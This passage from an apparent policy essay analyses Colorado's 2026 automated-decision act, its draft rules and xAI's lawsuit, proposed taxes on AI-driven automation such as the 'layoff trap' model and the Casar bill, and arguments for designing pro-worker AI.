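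The applicant now learns that the tool influenced her rejection and who developed it, information that the Workday applicants had to seek through litigation. If the tool misread her employment history, she can have the data corrected and ask a person to reconsider. But she would need data on other applicants to show that the model passes fewer people from her group, and the act does not give her that data.

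Individual review is also a poor substitute for a better model. The current model rejects 20 good workers from group A. If one in ten asks for a review and the reviewer corrects every mistake, two get another chance. The alternative model would have rejected eight fewer good workers from the group without anyone having to request a review.

If the applicant sues for discrimination, the new provision on fault may help her name the developer as a defendant. Workday spent more than a year disputing whether a vendor could be liable at all. A Colorado developer could still argue that the applicant must base its liability on older law, because the 2026 act creates no new private right to sue.

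### Whether Colorado gave up on prevention

The change in developers' duties supports the view that Colorado moved from preventing discrimination to requiring disclosure and remedies. The 2026 act imposes no general duty of care and does not require impact assessments or reports to the attorney general of discovered discrimination. In *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, Boudjalis described the draft behind the act as a shift from prescriptive governance to disclosure and transparency.

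However, most of the remedies were already in the 2024 act, which gave people notice, reasons, correction and appeal. That act required deployers to give the principal reasons for a decision, which the text of the 2026 act does not. It also required human review where technically feasible, while the 2026 act requires it where commercially reasonable, which makes the review easier for a company to avoid. Colorado therefore removed most of the preventive duties and kept the individual remedies, some in weaker form.

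It is also unclear how much discrimination the 2024 act would have prevented. The act did not set a maximum disparity or require developers to choose the fairest available model. Because compliance created a presumption of reasonable care, some companies might have concentrated on producing the right documents. Still, a developer that had to describe its evaluation to every customer would have found it harder to skip evaluation altogether.

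PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) instead interprets the change as a shift of attention from the technology to its outcomes. The provisions on fault support this interpretation, since a developer that may have to pay for discriminatory decisions has a reason to prevent them. But the incentive depends on applicants suing and winning, and most of them will lack evidence about their group as a whole. The 2024 act would have required companies to look for that evidence themselves.

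### Why the legislature changed its mind

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, as Forman, Glasser and Shah recount in *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. The act's start date moved from February 1 to June 30, 2026. According to the legislative staff summary *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), the legislature passed the replacement after several task forces had met. A working group convened by the governor had published a draft that March.

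The sponsors presented the new act as a compromise. They said in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that people denied a job or housing deserved to know the criteria used and to correct mistakes, and that this should be possible without onerous demands on developers and businesses. Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 act in the Senate, also sponsored its replacement.

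Some civil-rights groups testified for the bill, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Community Economic Defense Project, according to a hearing summary from the Colorado General Assembly (2026). Their support makes it harder to describe the new act simply as a victory for business. But it doesn't show that they considered the new act stronger than the 2024 act, since the realistic alternative may have been further delay.

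The Trump administration objected to Colorado's old approach even after the state had decided to replace it. Two months after Polis signed the new act, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal singled out the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

### The draft rules

The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027. The first draft, the Colorado Attorney General's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August and would restore some of what the legislature removed. Deployers would again have to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision and could not just cite "internal standards." If a score was one of those reasons, they would have to disclose the score and the data behind it.

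The same draft would require developers to explain how deployers should monitor the technology, including by analyzing aggregate data where appropriate. An employer that followed these instructions might discover a disparity that no individual complaint would reveal. A company that builds another developer's technology into its own product would have to pass on the original developer's documentation. Developers could withhold trade secrets, but they would have to cite a legal basis and still provide enough information to meet their duties.

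The attorney general published a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The main dispute is over how to tell whether the technology influenced a decision. Under the October draft, officials would presume that it did if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the applicant and the decision matched that output. An employer could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that someone had independently reviewed substantial information.

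Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this test confuses correlation with causation. The objection has some force. If a tool and a recruiter each judge 80% of applicants correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 68% of applicants even if the recruiter ignores the tool's output. But an applicant can't see how the recruiter reached a decision, while the employer can keep records of it. Without a presumption, employers could avoid the act too easily by saying a person made the final choice.

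Crenshaw also wanted deployers to disclose categories of data sources instead of naming each one, and argued that revealing scores could help people reverse-engineer a model. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and when companies must comply. Technology and banking groups made similar complaints about timing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC, together with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, asked for stronger rules.

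The attorney general's office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw replied that such a promise does not bind later decisions. The office may also have little capacity to pursue other violations. The legislature gave it $46,190 for the work in the fiscal year in which the act takes effect, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 additional employees.

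### xAI's lawsuit

In April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued over the 2024 act. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was on hold and that the case was continuing in October. The 2026 act does not replace the old provisions until January 1, 2027, six months after they were due to start. Without the hold, developers might have had to comply with the old duties for those six months and then switch to the new ones. The old duties never operated in practice, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) described the 2024 act on November 20 as "never implemented".

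Courts usually dismiss challenges to laws that are no longer in force, so xAI may have to challenge the 2026 act instead if it wants to continue its case after January 1. That challenge would mainly concern the act's disclosure and review requirements. Even if xAI won, developers could still face claims under Colorado's older discrimination laws.

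## Taxing automation to pay for lost jobs

People who lose their jobs because AI can do the work more cheaply are in a weaker legal position than the applicants suing Workday, because usually nobody has broken the law. An employer in the United States may generally replace workers with software unless a contract forbids it or the dismissals are discriminatory. The software's developer has no contract with those workers. Self-employed people can't sue a competitor just for taking their customers. As early as 1410, English judges ruled against two Gloucester schoolmasters who had sued a rival because his new school forced them to lower their fees.

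Pigou's argument about outdated machinery gives economists a similar reason for leaving such losses alone. They call a loss that reaches someone only through prices or wages a pecuniary externality. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document but has to cut the fee to $30 to match an AI system. The translator loses $70 and the client gains $70. If the system had instead deleted $70 worth of the translator's finished work, the translator would have lost the same amount, but nobody would have gained it. Only the deletion makes society poorer, and Pigouvian taxes are normally meant for such harms. If clients had to give their savings to the translator, they would have no reason to look for a cheaper translation.

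The argument is less convincing for workers who have no savings and need years to learn another occupation.

### When displaced workers cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) identified a case in which a loss through wages does make the economy less efficient. In its model, automation lowers the pay of workers in one occupation. Those workers expect to earn more once they have retrained or changed occupations, so they want to borrow against their future pay, but lenders will not lend them enough.

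Suppose the interest rate is 5%, so a firm deciding when to automate treats $100 now as worth $105 next year. A displaced worker who is behind on the rent might give up $130 next year for $100 now. Slower automation would give the worker more income in the early years, when it matters most. The worker may value that income more than the delay costs everyone else, but the firm has no reason to take this into account. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government should tax automation during the transition even if it does not care about inequality.

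A more detailed version of the model was fitted to US data, including wages in different occupations since 1980. Under the best tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain as much as they would from 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose the equivalent of 0.19% and later generations 0.08%.

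The argument assumes that the government cannot get enough money to displaced workers directly. If it could, the workers would not need to borrow, and this reason for slowing automation would no longer apply. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that, to help as much as the tax, wage supplements would have to total about $20,000 for the average affected worker. That would cost far more than the United States budgets for its program for workers displaced by trade.

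### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) describe how a firm that automates reduces its rivals' sales as well as its own, because workers who lose their wages spend less. This problem would arise even if workers could borrow freely.

Their model has *N* identical firms, each with the same number of tasks and one worker on each task. A worker costs *w* and AI costs *c*, so automating a task saves the firm

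*s* = *w* − *c*

A displaced worker recovers a share *η* of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

Suppose the wage is 1, the AI cost is 0.3, displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, and workers spend half their income in this market. Then *s* is 0.7 and *ℓ* is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35.

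Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share *α* of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs an additional *kα*, where *k* measures how quickly the work gets harder. The firms split the market's sales equally, so each bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the sales that its own automation destroys. It keeps automating until the next task brings no further profit:

*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα* = 0, which gives *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

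With five firms and *k* equal to 1, each firm automates 0.7 − 0.07, or 63% of its tasks. If the firms chose together, they would count the whole loss of sales, and each would automate

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

which is 35%. The table shows how much one firm gains or loses per task, compared with a market in which nobody automates.

| | The firm automates 35% | The firm automates 63% |
|---|---|---|
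| Its four rivals automate 35% | 0.061 | 0.100 |
| Its four rivals automate 63% | −0.017 | 0.022 |

Whatever its rivals do, the firm earns about 0.039 more by automating 63% than by stopping at 35%. But when all five automate 63%, each gains only 0.022, compared with 0.061 if they had all stopped at 35%. Workers' total income also falls to 56% of its original level instead of 76%. Even though the firms can foresee these losses, none has a reason to automate less on its own.

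Coase's solution, bargaining, does not work well here. If four of the five firms agreed to maximize their combined profit, they would still automate 42% of their tasks, because they would ignore the fifth firm's losses. Each of the four would also profit by secretly breaking the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that the firm imposes on its rivals:

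*τ* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)

In the example, the tax is 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28. A firm that pays it automates 0.7 − 0.28 − 0.07 = 0.35, or 35% of its tasks.

The optimum of 35% maximizes the firms' joint profit, so a cartel would choose it. A monopolist would choose the same share without any tax, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. The calculation gives no weight to workers' income for its own sake. With these numbers, a planner who gave workers' income one-third of the weight and profits two-thirds would allow no automation.

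A basic income, paid equally to everyone, would not change how much the firms automate. If it raised each firm's sales by 0.1 per task, every figure in the table would rise by 0.1, and a firm would still earn 0.039 more by automating 63%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas limit this finding to payments that people receive whether or not they have a job.

Wage insurance, which pays only displaced workers, does affect the result because it raises *η*. If workers recovered 60% of their pay instead of 30%, *ℓ* would fall to 0.2. Firms would automate slightly more (66%) because displaced workers would still be spending. But the optimum would rise to 50%, so the gap between the two would shrink from 28 percentage points to 16.

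### Testing the assumptions

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the excess automation a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that nobody else gains. This is doubtful, because the lost sales are a pecuniary externality. Firms in the basic model produce the same amount however much they automate, so weaker demand lowers the price rather than the output. Buyers who still have money pay less, and joint profit does not include their gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a related point, that when AI produces more than the workers it replaces, lower prices let each dollar buy more, so their measure understates the gain in real consumption. The tax of 0.28 that would be best for the firms might therefore not be best for society.

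The basic model also fixes wages, but unemployed workers may accept lower pay, which makes replacing them less attractive. If the wage in the example fell to 0.8, firms would automate 44% of their tasks, while the optimum at that wage would be 22%. The gap would narrow but not close, since each firm would still bear only a fifth of the sales it destroyed. If the wage fell to 0.3, the cost of AI, firms would stop automating because AI would no longer be cheaper than workers.

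Another assumption in the basic model is that the firms' owners spend nothing in this market. If they spent half their profits there, firms would automate 58% of their tasks, still well above the optimum of 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem would be larger in a model with many industries, because workers laid off in one industry buy less from all the others. But owners also spend their profits in other industries, so the total effect on demand could be positive or negative.

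Finally, the government has to know how much each firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it could roughly measure this from payroll and purchasing records, and that even an imprecise tax would help. From these records, the government could tell that a company had dismissed its customer-support staff and bought an AI service. It would learn much less about a new company that used AI from the start and never hired support staff, though that company might put an older competitor's workers out of a job. Firms might also move automated work abroad, where one country's tax would not apply.

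### Evidence that AI is costing jobs

Some large employers have blamed AI for layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents, and that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. They also report that more than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, with AI cited as a main reason in over half the cases.

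These figures rely largely on employers' explanations, and a company may prefer citing AI to admitting that it overhired or that sales were weak. They also leave out any jobs that AI created. The paper also reports that about 80% of US workers have jobs with tasks that language models could affect, but this figure measures exposure, not unemployment. It cites early research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which suggests that the effects fall most heavily on entry-level workers.

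If the layoff trap were already operating on a large scale, crowded industries should be laying off many workers while their profits fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March 2026 that displacement had not reached the scale or speed needed to produce this pattern. They describe their paper as identifying a vulnerability, not diagnosing a crisis.

Better layoff records would help, and members of Congress have proposed several ways to collect them. Employers with at least 100 workers must already give 60 days' notice of certain mass layoffs. If AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoff, a June 2026 draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require the employer to say so in the notice, describe the AI and how it was used, and estimate the percentage of the job losses due to it (Fisher Phillips, *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*). A separate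 House bill would make large employers and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

These reports would miss companies that respond to AI by hiring fewer people, which may affect entry-level workers most. An employer that expected the reports to lead to a tax would also have a reason to attribute its layoffs to something else.

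### A tax that follows wages

The right tax depends heavily on whether AI mostly replaces workers or makes them more productive. In the example, if displaced workers soon found jobs that paid as well as their old ones, *ℓ* would be zero and so would the right tax. A tax still set at 0.28 would hold automation at 42% when the best share was 70%. If AI moved people into better-paid jobs, the formula would give a negative tax, or a subsidy.

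Choi and Connell, in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, found the same weakness in a larger model of the economy. A fixed tax designed for a world in which AI replaces labor causes large losses if AI instead makes human work more valuable, and a fixed subsidy fails if AI does replace labor. Since even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about which will happen, Choi and Connell propose a rule under which the government would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidize it when they rise. Of the policies they compared, only this one improved welfare in both cases.

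The proposal would first remove any difference in how the tax system treats labor and capital. It would then introduce a national sales tax on the use of AI, with a rate that could go below zero. An independent body would tie the rate to unemployment caused by AI or to changes in real wages. Isolating AI's effect would be hard, because wages also fall in recessions and when energy prices rise. If the body mistook an ordinary recession for the effect of AI, it would raise the tax just when businesses were struggling.

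Other economists also think the timing matters. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) found in *Workers’ Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, summarizing their research in Brookings' *Future tax policy*, support some tax reforms now but warn that others would be counterproductive until AI is far more autonomous.

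### The Casar bill

On August 6, 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would tax large AI companies on either the value of their tokens (the small units of data that a model processes) or their revenue from AI, whichever results in the larger payment. Osmonbekov reports that the rates would start at 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue while unemployment was 5% or lower, and would rise with unemployment.

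A company with $1 billion in AI revenue would therefore owe at least $30 million, and more only if its tokens were worth over $1.5 billion. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an unofficial summary, adds that the tax would cover transactions beginning a year after the bill became law, and that the rates would depend on U-4, an unemployment measure that includes people who have given up looking for work.

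Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a different rule because the developer might not sell access to them. Under the bill described in Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys such a model would pay if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. This part of the bill comes closest to a tax on automation itself.

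The revenue would fund a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, unions, nonprofits and educational institutions to create jobs in areas like housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Displaced workers would not have to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI. A similar requirement to prove causation could defeat the claims of many patients who were passed over because of Optum's score. But the workers would also have no right to compensation for their losses, and an unemployed programmer might not want or be able to do the new jobs.

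### Changing behavior or raising money

Casar says the tax would pay for new jobs and also save existing ones by helping to offset a tax advantage that companies get from automating. Whether that advantage exists is disputed. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that US law taxes income from capital more lightly than income from labor. Tax Foundation's *AI tax policy* replies that firms can deduct the full cost of wages but have often had to spread deductions for equipment over several years, which makes those deductions worth less.

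The bill's starting rates would do little to discourage automation. In the earlier example, AI costs 0.3 per task, and the corrective tax of 0.28 would nearly double that. If an AI company passed on a 3% tax in full, it would add only 0.009 per task, and firms would automate 62.1% of their tasks instead of 63%.

The 3% tax would also raise little money from these firms, covering about 1% of the income their displaced workers lost, compared with 40% under the corrective tax. However, the bill would also collect money from AI use that displaces nobody. A hospital whose nurses use AI to write up their notes would pay more for it, just like a company that used AI to close its call center. The tax is therefore a better source of revenue but a worse correction, since it does not target the uses that eliminate jobs.

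The two aims conflict more generally, as the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves less to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) add a third reason to tax AI, which is to pay for government oversight. They also warn that harms to people's rights, such as discrimination, may be poorly suited to taxation.

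Most of the other proposals in Congress also seem better suited to raising money than to changing employers' decisions. The table draws on Osmonbekov's article, Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, and Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

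| Sponsor | Who would pay | What the money would fund |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Casar | Large AI companies, on tokens or AI revenue | New jobs in housing, care, infrastructure and other areas |
| Senator Kelly | The largest technology companies | Programs for workers and unemployment benefits |
| Senator Wyden | Data-center operators, on gross receipts | Not settled, with priority for people harmed by AI's economic effects |
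| Representative Salinas | Data centers above 1 megawatt, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, waste cleanup and infrastructure |
| Senator Sanders | Companies with over $200 million in AI receipts, through a one-time 50% tax paid in stock | Payments to Americans, or other uses that Congress chooses |

A data center uses the same electricity whether its models replace workers or help them, so a tax on electricity gives employers no particular reason to keep staff. It makes more sense as a charge for the burden data centers place on the grid. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, whom Leddy quotes, expect a specific tax on AI to do "far less than its supporters hope". They would instead change how the United States taxes capital in general, since much of the gain from AI is likely to go to its owners.

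### What a developer would owe

Current law generally requires nothing of a developer whose system takes over someone's job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would tax the firm that automates, which is usually the deployer. The developer would lose some sales but owe no tax for its customers' layoffs. Casar's bill would levy its main tax on the developer, which would have to track its tokens and AI revenue. The proposed duties to report layoffs fall on employers, since a developer seldom knows whom its customers have dismissed.

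None of these measures would make a developer change its model. The system that translates a document for $30 works as its developer intended, and correcting its specification would restore the translator's fee only if it made the system worse or more expensive. The developer could instead build tools that help translators do more or better work, but Casar's tax would apply to those tools at the same rate.

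## Designing AI to work with people rather than replace them

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that governments should encourage developers to build more tools that help workers. They think the number of jobs AI eliminates depends partly on what developers choose to build, and that developers currently put too much effort into automation.

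In one account, a technology is pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise, in this account, earns high pay only if a valuable activity requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training. A technology can therefore lower people's pay without taking their jobs, by making their knowledge easy to replace.

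### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by their effect on expertise.

| Type | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks faster | An electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall, since extra output may lower prices | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: existing machines improve | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall, for the same reason | Ambiguous |
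| Automation: a machine takes over a task | A robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
| Expertise-leveling: less-trained workers can do experts' tasks | A device that reads blood oxygen without a blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating: people do work that needs new expertise | Fiber-optic cabling | Rises | Yes |

They don't consider automation bad in itself, since it often lowers prices and sometimes raises wages. But they credit new tasks with most of the demand for labor that offset past automation. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had specialties that did not exist in 1940. The new work did not always help people who had lost their jobs, however. After 1980, much of it required more education than displaced factory and office workers had.

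Most technologies combine several of these types, and a developer's choices affect the mix. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine two tools for repairing aircraft. The "Automator" would direct "any kid with a screwdriver" through each repair, so airlines would no longer need to pay for trained mechanics. The "Assistant" would recommend tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who could then handle rarer and more complex faults. A third tool, "Liftoff", would train aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, a field with almost no workers to displace.

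Some AI tools designed to work with people rather than replace them already exist. A tool from the electrical company Schneider Electric drafts maintenance recommendations for engineers to correct, and reportedly halves the time they spend on reports. There are no data on its effect on wages. A Chinese delivery app added a chatbot that converts speech to text and back, so that couriers with hearing impairments could deal with customers by phone. The chatbot brought their customer reviews, which had been worse than other couriers', up to the same level.

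### One support system, two designs

Suppose a company wants to answer customers' questions more cheaply. Using the same language model, a developer could sell the company either a system that answers customers by itself or one that suggests replies to a human agent, who decides what to send.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI assistant that advised agents at a large customer-support operation. The company introduced it in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) adds that the study covered 5,179 agents, that those with the assistant were less likely to quit, and that newer and less skilled agents gained most while the most skilled gained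 little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) points out that these results are consistent with the assistant spreading the best agents' methods to everyone else. Its own field experiment, on support staff at Alibaba, suggests that an assistant can even disrupt top performers' work.

To see what a 14% gain could mean for jobs, suppose 100 agents each resolve 20 questions a day, or 2,000 in total. With the assistant, each would resolve 22.8. Suppose also that the automated system could answer 60% of questions alone, and that the rest are no harder than average.

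| | No AI | AI advises agents | AI answers 60% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents needed for 2,000 questions a day | 100 | 88 | 40 |
| Questions a day that would keep 100 agents busy | 2,000 | 2,280 | 5,000 |

The assistant preserves many more jobs than the automated system, but it still eliminates 12 if customers ask no more questions than before. The company might well attract 14% more questions by offering better or cheaper support. With the automated system, it would need two and a half times as many questions to keep everyone employed.

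Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured how much agents got done, not how many people the company later hired. Lower turnover doesn't settle the hiring question either, because there are fewer vacancies to fill when staff stay longer. They also didn't compare the assistant with a system that answers without a human agent. Brynjolfsson has also studied job losses directly, and Acemoglu described him to Fortune (2026) as "the main scholar showing the potential job losses from AI".

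The design can also change after the sale. Each time a human agent accepts or corrects a suggestion, the company gets another example it could use to train a system that works without human agents.

A developer that wanted agents to become more skilled, not just faster, would have to do more than keep a person in charge of the "send" button. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn't just happen. Companies need to act* describes design principles from Acemoglu and Zana Buçinca, who studies how people interact with AI. Under these principles, the developer would train the system on data from the agents' trade. The software might ask agents for their own diagnosis before showing its recommendation, so that they don't rely on it blindly. It might also adjust its help to each agent's skill and the difficulty of the question.

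### Why companies might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why companies might not want to buy an AI assistant without government encouragement, even if it makes their workers more productive. For example, some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because a profitable product depends on their knowledge, and managers may want to make those workers easier to replace.

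Suppose such a product earns 100, which workers and shareholders split equally. A new system lowers the total to 90 but makes the workers so easy to replace that the company can cut their share to 25. Shareholders now get 65, so they gain 15 while the workers lose 25. Managers would buy the system even though it makes the business less productive. This is a better reason to intervene than the translator's lost fee, because the workers lose more than the shareholders gain. Managers in conflict with a union may have a similar reason to prefer automation.

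Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups often build on their platforms or sell to them. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make it harder to change direction. Expectations can have the same effect. In a later essay, Acemoglu wrote that businesses expect technology companies to offer only automation tools and plan accordingly, while technology companies expect businesses to want little else (IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026)).

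Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology. Many AI researchers regard artificial general intelligence, which would exceed human abilities at every cognitive task, as the highest goal of their field. A researcher with that goal may see an AI assistant for electricians as a distraction.

The evidence that the market neglects pro-worker AI is limited. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist, and rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment. In the abstract of their working paper, they say only that the market failures "may lead to underinvestment". They also argue that AI suits collaboration because an adviser can be useful despite some mistakes, while an automated system has to be nearly flawless. But this advantage shrinks as AI becomes more reliable, which gives employers more reason to remove the worker it advises.

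### What the nine policies would require

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine directions for policy. Most would change what is profitable without telling developers what to build.

| Policy direction | Would it bind developers? |
|---|---|
| Use public spending on health care and education to favor pro-worker AI | Only those that want the contracts |
| Build AI expertise in government | No |
| Direct research grants toward pro-worker AI | Only those that accept grants |
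| Hold competitions for public funding | Only those that enter |
| Tax hiring and investment in equipment or software more equally | No, it would change employers' costs |
| Enforce antitrust law more strictly | Yes, on mergers and predatory pricing |
| Give workers a voice in how employers use AI | Possibly, though limits on surveillance and untested AI would mainly bind employers |
| Protect workers' expertise from unpaid use in training | Yes, on the data they may use or must pay for |
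| Loosen occupational licensing | No, it would let more workers do tasks with AI's help |

None of these policies would require the developer in the support example to choose the assistant over the automated system. Rules on training data come closest, because the developer might have to pay support agents to use their conversations. But the assistant is trained on the same conversations, so these rules could make it more expensive too.

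Public spending might have more influence. Government insurance programs paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion the United States spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. A state could buy software that suggests lesson plans to teachers but not software meant to replace teachers. The developer would then have to meet the government's specification.

### Whether anyone can identify pro-worker AI

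The economist Joshua Gans sees a paradox in the definition of a pro-worker tool. Such a tool is supposed to expand people's abilities and make expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. When few people could read, those who could had a large advantage. Universal education reduced that advantage, yet few would call it bad for workers. Similarly, the support assistant helps a new agent do better work, but the company may then decide it no longer needs to pay for an experienced one.

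Acemoglu and colleagues accept that a tool can help one worker at another's expense, so they class expertise-leveling technologies as ambiguous. They do not appear to have published a direct answer to the alleged paradox, but their essay suggests a partial one. If a technology creates enough demand for a new skill, more people can acquire it and still earn good money. For example, the title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. Gans's objection is stronger against the other technologies, and few real tools are as clearly pro-worker as the hypothetical tool Liftoff.

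Other critics doubt that a tool's designers can predict its effect on jobs. As AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) recounts, people expected cash machines to eliminate bank tellers, but the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Teller jobs declined later, when smartphones let people bank without visiting a branch, although nobody had designed the iPhone to imitate a teller. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, uses that decline to argue that the effect on labor depends on the economy, not on the technology.

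Acemoglu and colleagues partly concede this too. They compare Empowerment Companion, which guides cleaners through their work, with Amazon Flex, an app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess the underlying technology is much the same, and admit they cannot forecast which approach will prevail. At the essay's launch, Johnson still rejected the view that nobody can or should change technology's direction, and called the current path "avoidable" (The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026)).

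A developer can decide whether a system acts without a person's approval and how closely it monitors workers. Lawmakers could regulate those features, but it would make little sense to hold a developer to a predicted number of jobs. Tadepalli thinks the proposals on tax, antitrust and workers' rights are coherent, but says they would redistribute AI's gains rather than create a different kind of AI.

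The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes steering AI away from automation, even if doing so is possible. Its *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) argues that society becomes richer when fewer people can produce the same output and the others do something else. It cites government figures showing that about 66% of people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years had found another, and that most of those in new full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. But these figures cover displacement of every kind, and AI could affect many similar jobs at once. About a third of the workers also had no new job, though some may have retired.

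### The buyer's specification and other people's interests

Suppose the support company orders a system that can correctly answer 60% of questions on its own. If the system invents refund policies, it fails the company's specification, and the company may be entitled to a repair or a refund. If the system meets the specification and the company dismisses 60 agents, the developer has delivered what the company ordered, even though the agents had no part in writing the order.

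The agents' job losses are not a side effect in the AI safety sense, because the system's purpose was to replace their labor, just as the robot's purpose was to cut down the neighbor's hedge. The losses are a specification failure only if the specification should have included the agents' interests as well as the buyer's.

Acemoglu seems to favor this broader view. He said in remarks republished by the MIT Stone Center that AI agents should be "optimized so that they can improve human capabilities". When people say that AI is misaligned with human objectives, he has asked "Which humans? Whose objectives?", since the interests of AI leaders differ from those of workers. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, agrees that a person always chooses the objective and that the public may not notice the biases in that choice.

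Still, harm to outsiders does not by itself make a design defective. If it did, every cheaper product that took sales from competitors would be defective. The law overrides a buyer's wishes when the product would violate outsiders' rights. For example, an employer that commissions software to reject older applicants cannot defend it by saying that it works as requested. Workers generally have no comparable right to stop an employer from replacing them with AI.

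Product liability law would be a poor way to create that right. It generally compensates people for physical injuries and damaged property, not for lost income alone. A court applying the risk-utility test would also count lower labor costs as part of the product's usefulness. The assistant is a feasible alternative design, but it needs 88 agents instead of 40, so the buyer would lose most of the savings it wanted. The developer also does not dismiss anyone. The law leaves that decision to the employer, which could keep all 100 agents and offer better support.

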